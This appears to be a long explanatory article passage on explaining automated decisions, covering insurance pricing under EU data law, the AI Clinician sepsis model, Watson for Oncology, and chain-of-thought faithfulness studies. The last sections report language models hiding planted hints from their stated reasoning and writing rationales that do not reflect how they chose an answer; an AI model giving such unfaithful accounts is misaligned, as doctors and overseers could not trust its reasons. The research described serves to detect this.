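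The researchers also could not say where the remaining £28 came from, because they had no access to the insurers' full algorithms. In an earlier quote test, researchers at the University of Bristol collected over 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only her location. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) reports that drivers in more deprived areas paid 15–20% extra, which the Bristol researchers also could not directly account for.

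### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The companies that set these prices could say more about them, and EU law sometimes requires them to. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person affected by an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract.

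An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

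CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision in court. By then, there were signs that the little information she had received was wrong. The score Dun & Bradstreet showed her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the original refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

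An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that determined those values. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the company's calculation was. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because she could not use either to understand and contest the decision.

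The judges suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The company would, in effect, run a paired test on its own system and report the outcome. This answer has the same limit as a quote test. CK would learn, for instance, that a different address would have got her the contract, but not why the company gave addresses that effect.

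The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet used one assessment for the operator and showed CK another, it has to explain the difference. She is also entitled to the credit profile itself, and to check that the personal data in it is correct.

A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the judges held that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person sees. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. CK may therefore have to rely on the authority or court to check the information for her.

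### How far this reaches insurance

The CJEU did not discuss insurance, so applying the judgment to a premium requires some interpretation. The judgment covers decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An online quote that no employee reviews appears to meet the automation requirement. An insurer might argue that its staff set the rules, much as IAG's subsidiaries cited business judgment, but writing general rules is different from reviewing one customer's price.

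Significance is harder to establish. Being refused compulsory car insurance, or paying €1,000 extra for it, seems at least as serious as losing a €10 phone contract. The €8 surcharge for being born in Rome probably isn't. Most disputes would fall between these amounts, and the judgment sets no threshold. It also came after Britain left the EU, so it doesn't bind British courts.

An earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA*, may help customers get an explanation of scores that insurers buy from outside vendors. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the judges held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A customer could therefore argue that the vendor owes an explanation too, which would help where the insurer has never seen the formula. The argument is stronger for a refusal than for a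 small change in price.

On 6 August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2025) published an Opinion on AI addressed to national insurance supervisors. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out that the Opinion interprets existing insurance and data protection law and adds no new rules. It covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it applies to car insurance pricing. *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* lists the principles in the draft, which include fairness, sound data governance, orderly records and the ability to "meaningfully explain" outcomes.

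A driver can't enforce the Opinion, but the records could matter, because an insurer that keeps each version of its model can still investigate a price months after setting it. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for pricing specialists, calls the documentation template in the Opinion's first annex the closest thing any regulator has published to a worked example for non-life pricing.

The AI Act treats types of insurance differently. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance, although Byrne, writing while the Act was still forthcoming, described insurance in general as high-risk. According to RiskTemplate (2026), life and health insurers will have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance and technical documentation, and register their systems in an EU database.

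These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and some older commentary still gives that date. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

### From a refusal to a usable answer

Suppose a woman born in Casablanca lives in Milan and gets an online car insurance quote of €640. She enters the same details with Milan as her birthplace, and the price falls to €515. She then repeats the original query and gets €640 again, so the difference is unlikely to be random. She can't buy the €515 policy, because it's based on a false birthplace, but she now has evidence that her real one costs her €125. People can also run such a test by phone. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* describes how Udo Enwerenezor, who has Italian and Nigerian nationality,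 noticed in 2002, after phoning one insurer twice, that insurers used birthplace.

She writes to the insurer and asks for:

- a copy of the personal data behind the quote, including any scores bought from other companies
- confirmation of whether an employee reviewed the price
- the premium she would have received if her birthplace, claims record or mileage had been different, with everything else the same

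The insurer replies that its formula is a trade secret. She answers that she hasn't asked for the formula, and that under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the insurer must submit any secret information to the authority or a court rather than simply refuse. The insurer then sends a general leaflet saying that premiums depend on "age, residence, claims history and other factors". This is also inadequate, because it doesn't explain what happened to her own data. She complains to the data protection authority and attaches her three quotes. If the authority accepts that the premium affects her significantly, it can order the insurer to explain. A usable answer might look like this:

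| Change | Premium |
|---|---|
| None | €640 |
| Born in Milan | €515 |
| Claims class 1 instead of 4 | €560 |
| 10,000 km a year instead of 30,000 | €625 |

Italian claims classes run from 1, the best, to 18. She sees that the insurer has put her in class 4, although her records show class 1. Correcting the error would save her €80. She could have found the error in the copy of her data even if the authority had decided that the quote was not significant enough for an explanation. The birthplace surcharge is a matter for the insurance supervisor, which in 2014 asked companies to stop using country of birth.

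She could also check the explanation against her own quotes. If the insurer's table had shown €640 for a driver born in Milan, she could have pointed to the €515 quote. CK had no such evidence, because she couldn't submit a second application with one fact changed.

The main obstacle to getting an explanation is time. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and she was still trying to get an explanation when the CJEU ruled more than five years later. A driver who needs cover next week will do better to collect quotes from several insurers, since some probably don't charge extra for her birthplace.

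## The AI Clinician and drug doses in sepsis

A computer's treatment advice is hard to judge because a doctor can't treat the same patient twice to compare two doses, whereas a driver can request a second insurance quote with one fact changed. This is especially true when doctors disagree about how to treat the illness, as they do with sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low.

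More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors in intensive care raise these patients' blood pressure with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and with vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which narrow the blood vessels. In the traditional sequence described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors set a target for mean arterial pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, and give fluids until more fluid stops helping. The usual minimum is 30 ml per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70 kg patient. If the patient is still in shock, doctors then start a vasopressor.

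The dispute is about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and starting vasopressors earlier might let doctors give less. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that decades of research have left open, including how much fluid an individual patient needs and when to start vasopressors. Randomised trials have not found a difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the influence of these treatments on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". In a bedside simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors who had the same information about a patient prescribed widely different doses.

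### From patient records to a dose

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Nature Medicine, 2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues proposed learning better doses from the records of past patients. Their system, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that earns the largest total reward. Programs usually learn this by trial and error, but letting one experiment on patients would be unethical, so the researchers had it learn from what doctors had already done.

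The researchers started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80% of them to build the model. The program divides each stay into four-hour steps and describes each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorts the steps into 750 groups with similar values, called states. Each state has a centre, the average of its members, and a new patient belongs to the state with the nearest centre.

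The treatments form a grid. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

For every state and combination of doses, the program counts how often patients moved to each other state over the next four hours, and turns the counts into probabilities. It ignores moves that occurred fewer than five times. A patient who is alive after 90 days earns a reward of 100, and one who has died earns −100. The value of a dose follows from these numbers:

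```
Q(s, a) = Σ  T(s′, s, a) × [ R(s′) + γ × V(s′) ]
          s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the doses available in s
```

Q(s, a) is the value of giving dose a to a patient in state s. T(s′, s, a) is the probability that the patient then moves to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward on arrival, which is zero unless the stay has ended. V(s′) is the value of the new state if the program keeps choosing the best dose from then on. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The value of a dose is therefore the average value of the outcomes that may follow it, weighted by how often each followed in the records.

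Each state's value depends on the values of other states, so the program can't calculate them in one pass. It starts with random doses, works out the values, switches every state to its best dose and repeats until no dose changes. The result, called a policy, is a lookup table with one recommended combination of doses for each of the 750 states.

The researchers tested the policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. They estimated its average value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

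### One patient, traced through the table

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 61 mmHg and a heart rate of 112. The program puts her 48 values on a common scale and measures their distance from the 750 centres. The nearest centre is that of state 312. To keep the example short, assume that doctors have commonly used only two treatments in this state, and that patients then moved to one of three other states. The state and all the numbers are invented, but the AI Clinician follows these steps.

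| | Better state (value 80) | Similar state (value 40) | Worse state (value −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ml of fluid, no vasopressor | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 30 ml of fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 40% | 45% | 15% |

```
fluid:        0.99 × (0.30 × 80 + 0.50 × 40 − 0.20 × 20) = 39.6
vasopressor:  0.99 × (0.40 × 80 + 0.45 × 40 − 0.15 × 20) = 46.5
```

The vasopressor has the higher value, so the program recommends it and gives the dose as the median of the chosen level, perhaps 0.04 µg per kg per minute.

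Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician* makes its code public, so anyone with permission to use the patient data can repeat such a calculation. The arithmetic is much simpler than that of 2,000 boosted trees. But if the woman's doctor asks why she should get a vasopressor, the only answer is that patients in state 312 who got one were more likely to move to a better state. The drug may have caused this, or the patients' doctors may have noticed something reassuring that isn't among the 48 variables and given less fluid because of it. The calculation doesn't represent what the drug does to her blood vessels or heart.

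State 312 has no medical meaning either, and another run of the clustering might have grouped her with different patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built a similar system with 100 states from the same database. They ran the clustering four more times, changing just the random starting points, and the new runs recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower bound. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but it gives the woman's doctor no clinical reason to prefer the chosen model's dose to one from the other 499.

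The 2018 paper nevertheless described the recommendations as "individualized and clinically interpretable", based on a separate model that ranked the variables by how well they predicted whether a patient would get each drug. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues objected that a ranking over all patients doesn't explain an individual dose. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the ranking as a way to compare the policy with doctors' habits, but agreed that it doesn't make the treatment of an individual patient interpretable.

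### Judging a policy from other doctors' choices

Doctors use many drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand, so the lack of a reason for a dose would matter less if the AI Clinician had been shown to save lives. The evidence offered for this is the value of 84.5, but the AI Clinician was not used to treat any patient in the data. The researchers used data from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way to estimate how its policy would have performed, a method known as off-policy evaluation.

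The method they used, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done:

```
weight of a patient = product, over all steps of the stay, of

    probability that the program gives the dose the patient got
    -----------------------------------------------------------
    probability that doctors give that dose in that state

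value of the policy = weighted average of the patients' outcomes
```

If the program always gives the same dose in a given state, the patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the doctor chooses a different dose, and the patient drops out of the estimate. Patients with long stays therefore rarely remain in it. If doctors chose the program's dose half of the time, only one in 8,192 stays of 13 steps would match at every step.

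Gottesman and colleagues, whose group included three of the AI Clinician's creators, measured the effect in their own system. On average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all test patients, so they were unusual. Even for a policy of always giving the doctors' most common dose, only 167 patients had any weight. With one version of the method, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors, because only patients well enough to need neither counted towards its score.

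Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming that the program would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 dose combinations 1% of the time. This means no patient has a weight of exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over those 24 combinations, each mismatch still makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match would, so the estimate probably still depends on a small part of the data.

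The estimated benefit is also suspiciously large. Over a stay of 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the discount reduces a survivor's reward from 100 to about 88. The doctors' value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of roughly 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, or 8% without the discount. The 2018 paper notes that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality, so it would be surprising if redistributing doses of two old ones prevented more than half of the deaths.

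The paper's second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. A chart of mortality against the difference between the two doses is U-shaped. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar U from a policy that picked doses at random and from one that never treated anybody. For the policy of never treating, the difference is the dose the patient got. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference whether or not the drugs help. Komorowski and colleagues later pointed out another weakness of their chart. It averages the difference over the whole stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and then a litre too little counts as having received exactly the recommended doses.

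### Jeter's objections and the replies

Jeter and colleagues asked what the program had learned to do. They noticed in the 2018 paper's results that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models, which they said "does not pass the smell test". They had asked for the code in October 2018 but did not receive a link until February 2019, so they built their own version, which used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments.

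They published the case of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. They reasoned that doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway, so the program learns to associate treatment with death. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same tendency in their system, which recommended minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Hardly any such patients in the records had gone untreated, so the program had little data showing how badly untreated patients fare.

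Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a vasopressor can restore it, within a single step. The record may then show that a patient with normal average pressure received a vasopressor, and the program could learn from such records to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

The creators replied, fairly, that nobody can infer anything about the AI Clinician from one patient in a different model with different data. They also said that the no-drug policy scored well because the method judged it only on the healthiest patients. They added that their own policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, which shows that it hadn't simply learned to withhold treatment. But in explaining the no-drug policy's score, they conceded that the method behind the AI Clinician's 84.5 can rank an obviously dangerous policy above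 the doctors.

On safety, the creators pointed out that the program can only recommend treatments that doctors have used reasonably often. More than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or fewer had in the other 237. The creators accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data. They rejected the idea of rewarding the program for restoring blood pressure, because treatments that improve such short-term measures sometimes reduce survival.

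Their most important answer was that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients first. Several of them wrote about safety again in a 2022 case study led by Paul Festor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and Jeter's paper as evidence that sepsis programs can give unsafe advice in unusual cases.

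Sivaraman and colleagues found a related problem in their own newer program, which looks up the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past records and recommends the treatment after which the fewest patients died. A doctor could in principle read those records, but a neural network decides which ones count as similar. In 6,928 test patients, the program's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' choices overall. For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the estimate was lower than the doctors', though that gap could be due to chance. The drop from simpler to more complex cases was statistically significant. These estimates also come from weighted importance sampling and deserve the same caution, but they suggest that a program can do well on average and still give poor advice for the patients about whom doctors are most unsure.

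### What doctors did with the recommended dose

If the AI Clinician's recommendations came with explanations, doctors might be able to tell the good ones from the bad. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations change what doctors prescribe. The team, which included creators of the AI Clinician, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years of experience.

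Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for each patient for the next hour. The other 12 patients came from a pool of 24. The screen showed the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each, and the researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

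| Added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | p-value | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI dose clearly influenced the doctors, and the explanation had no measurable additional effect. The changes in the table probably exaggerate the influence, because the researchers counted a move in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement between doctors also produces a change. The 70 ml change for other doctors' doses was far from statistically significant. The table also doesn't prove that doctors trust a computer more than colleagues, since the AI and the other doctors recommended different doses.

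Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the advice more closely. Some said the listed variables made no physiological sense. The researchers suggest that the explanation may have been too basic, or that the doctors willing to follow the advice would have done so after seeing the dose alone.

The content of the explanation may matter more. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the centre of her state. For the woman with pneumonia, it might have shown that her age, heart rate and three laboratory results were typical of state 312. That accurately explains why the program put her there, but not why patients in state 312 should get a vasopressor, which her doctor needs to know. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how doctors would respond to a reason for the dose.

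The study also can't show whether the AI's recommended dose made the prescriptions better or worse, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. The advice didn't reliably make doctors more consistent. Their doses varied less when the recommended dose was lower than what doctors chose unaided, and more when it was higher.

### Vasopressin and randomised trials

The OVISS study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. Many of these patients get vasopressin as a second vasopressor, but doctors disagree about the timing. Guidelines suggest adding it once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.50 µg per kg per minute. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine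 and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37.

A doctor can immediately understand this advice as "start earlier" and compare it with trials of the same drug. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, makes this comparison and urges caution, because OVISS estimated a larger reduction in deaths than the trials would suggest. In pooled trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of patients not given them, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.04, so there may be no benefit.

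But those trials didn't test the learned rule, and the benefit could depend on timing. In the VASST trial, 778 patients received either norepinephrine alone or norepinephrine with vasopressin. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports no survival benefit overall. Among the less severely ill patients, who needed less norepinephrine, 35.8% of those given vasopressin had died after 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone. This fits the idea of starting earlier, but a benefit in only one subgroup is weak evidence.

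Unlike old records, a randomised trial could settle the matter. If early vasopressin is assigned at random, the patients who get it are no sicker on average than the rest, so a difference in deaths is much easier to attribute to the timing. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg per kg per minute. Doctors can depart from the threshold if they think a patient needs something else.

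VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, so it doesn't test whether a program can pick the right moment for each patient. Nagendran and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice. If the lower threshold in VASSPR saves lives, doctors can apply it by reading the dose off the infusion pump.

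## Treatment advice with citations, from Watson for Oncology to language models

The AI Clinician recommends a dose without giving a medical reason. Other systems show journal articles or a written argument next to their advice, which a doctor can read in a few minutes. Those reasons may be sound but unrelated to why the system chose the treatment.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous by winning the television quiz "Jeopardy!". In 2012 IBM arranged for doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, to train a version that would recommend cancer treatments. IBM began selling it as Watson for Oncology a few years later, and by 2018 the company counted 230 hospitals as users.

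Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in patients' data and clicked "Ask Watson". Watson then showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, with journal articles and other background. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it suggested a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already identified. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the background material gave him more confidence in the choice.

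The colour ranking came from Watson's training, not from the articles. For that training, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had specified how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. The training didn't take into account how long patients had lived after each treatment. A literature search supplied studies to go with the result.

STAT's reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session where three oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed what Watson should recommend when six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. There was little evidence for any option. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," but the group had to choose colours anyway.

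Watson's ranking came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, but users could easily get the wrong impression of its source. Jupiter's director of thoracic oncology described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation", and a nurse there mentioned the 300 journals it drew on.

On STAT's account of the system, the articles didn't cause Watson's rankings, because removing an article would have left the ranking unchanged, however sound and relevant the article was. The journals may have influenced the rankings indirectly, since the doctors who trained Watson read them. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said the hospital followed the evidence where it existed and gave its own recommendations where it didn't. A doctor in Florida who saw a green treatment with three articles next to it couldn't tell from the articles whether the evidence or the hospital's own recommendation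 had decided the colour.

### Invented patients and agreement studies

In July 2018 STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented to colleagues a year earlier. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. They had used "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, with only 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM executives had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients. Hospitals therefore had wrong information about where the training data came from, as well as a misleading picture of what the articles did.

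One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab. Bevacizumab's label carries a warning of "severe or fatal hemorrhage" and an instruction not to give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. The slides don't mention harm to any patient.

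The cancer centre also defended the invented cases. It said that standards of care change quickly, so old records show treatments that doctors have since abandoned, while invented patients let doctors teach the current ones. This argument is reasonable, and it applies to the AI Clinician, which can only recommend what doctors did in the past, but it doesn't explain why one or two doctors per cancer were enough. IBM replied that it had improved the software through 11 releases in a year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) notes that IBM also continued to say it had trained Watson on real patients.

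Most published research on Watson measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several of the results:

| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | Colon 81% |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | Stomach 78% |
| China | 79% | 96.9% | – |

In Thailand, regional guidelines often explained why doctors disagreed with Watson, while in China the main reason was cost. An unpublished Danish study found only about 33% agreement, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported that at a single hospital in Shanghai, Watson's advice matched the specialists' on 91% of 250 colorectal cases but only 72% of stage II rectal cancers.

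The definition of agreement matters even more. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. The agreement rate was about 82% if the doctors' choice could be either green or orange (the paper's own counts by stage add up to 84%), but 53% if it had to be green. On the looser definition, agreement ranged from 94% for stage I to III rectal cancer to 42% for stage IV stomach cancer.

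High agreement means that a hospital's doctors and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering would treat the same patients similarly. It doesn't show that the treatments work or that the articles support them. According to Norden's slides, IBM's agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". A Dutch company helping hospitals adopt Watson told STAT it wasn't interested in agreement and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

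IBM later acknowledged "wrong turns and setbacks" with Watson, in the words of The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). In 2022 IBM sold data and analytics assets from its health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which put them into a new company called Merative. Watson for Oncology isn't among the Merative product lines listed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data assets*.

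### How a language model writes a reason

People at IBM and the cancer centre at least knew where Watson's ranking came from. It is much harder to establish where a language model's advice comes from, because the same network writes both the advice and the reasons for it.

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful. If a doctor asks for a treatment and a rationale, the model writes both one piece at a time.

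The order makes a difference. If the treatment comes first, the written rationale can't have influenced it, because the rationale didn't exist yet. If the rationale comes first, the model has two routes to an answer:

```
direct route:            question ───────────────→ answer
through the reasoning:   question → rationale ───→ answer
```

When a model writes a rationale first, it calculates its answer from both the question and the rationale. The rationale can change the answer, but the model may reach the same answer from the question alone. Suppose a model recommends drug A in 90% of runs when it writes a rationale first and in 89% of runs when it answers immediately. The rationale then hardly affects the choice, even if every sentence in it is true, and no one can tell this by reading it.

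A language model's answer can include citations in two ways. The model may write a reference from what it learned in training, in which case the authors, title or findings can be wrong, or the article may not exist. Alternatively, a search program may first find articles and put passages from them before the question in the model's input. The cited article then exists and, unlike the articles that accompanied Watson's rankings, was available to the model before it answered, though the model might have given the same answer without it.

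### Planting a hint

The standard test of whether a rationale is faithful is the planted hint, such as the Stanford professor's supposed opinion. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes, the hint names an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, and a second language model judges whether each rationale mentions the hint:

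```
faithfulness = switched answers whose rationale mentions the hint
               --------------------------------------------------
                           all switched answers
```

If a model switches its answer on 100 questions and mentions the professor in 25 of the rationales, it scores 25%. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% across all types of hint, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 39%. Doctors' notes contain many such hints. "Dr Meyer suspects pulmonary embolism" at the top of a record could influence a model as the professor does, and the model's rationale might then list only symptoms.

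Another paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looks for contradictions instead. A model might answer yes both when asked whether drug A is safer than drug B and when asked whether B is safer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

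In the 2026 hint tests of *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% for honesty about the hint and OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9%. Longer reasoning did not guarantee honesty, since OLMo typically wrote about four times as much as GPT-OSS. Reasoning models produce a working text and then a final answer for the user. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its working texts but in none of its final answers, so a doctor who saw only the final answer would not have learned about the hint.

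### Editing the patient

Hint tests measure whether a model conceals an influence. For treatment advice, it matters at least as much whether the rationale responds to the patient's actual condition. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with 14 language models and four sets of medical questions. They changed details such as the patient's age, sex or severity of illness, then checked whether the new detail appeared in the reasoning and whether the answer changed.

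In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

Across 11 openly available models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning didn't mention the change in an average of 72.9% of cases. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the researchers count a case against the model only if the answer stays the same and the reasoning doesn't mention the new detail.

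That rule is somewhat harsh, because leaving out an irrelevant detail isn't unfaithful. A doctor choosing a drug for altitude sickness might not mention that the patient is 50 instead of 30 either. Writing "acute" when the question says "chronic" is a clearer failure, and the 72.9% includes both kinds of case. The rate is also a poor way to rank models. Meditron-7B had by far the lowest rate, at 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and changed its answers often.

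Two further experiments support the paper's conclusion better than the 72.9% does. When the researchers corrupted the written reasoning and let the model continue from there, accuracy typically stayed the same. Asking for no reasoning at all didn't lower accuracy either. Both results are what one would expect if the models mostly go directly from question to answer.

Researchers can also cut the reasoning off partway and ask for the answer at that point. *MamaReason* (2026) describes an earlier test of this kind by Lanham and colleagues. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test, keeping the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. In nine of the 11 open models, at least one of the shortened versions led to the original answer in 64% to 93% of cases.

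In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed single steps from language models' reasoning on medical questions. They found that only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and that removing a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. This doesn't prove that the other 90% were useless. If a rationale mentions kidney failure twice, deleting either sentence may change nothing even though the kidney failure decided the answer. The study was also small and used only multiple-choice questions.

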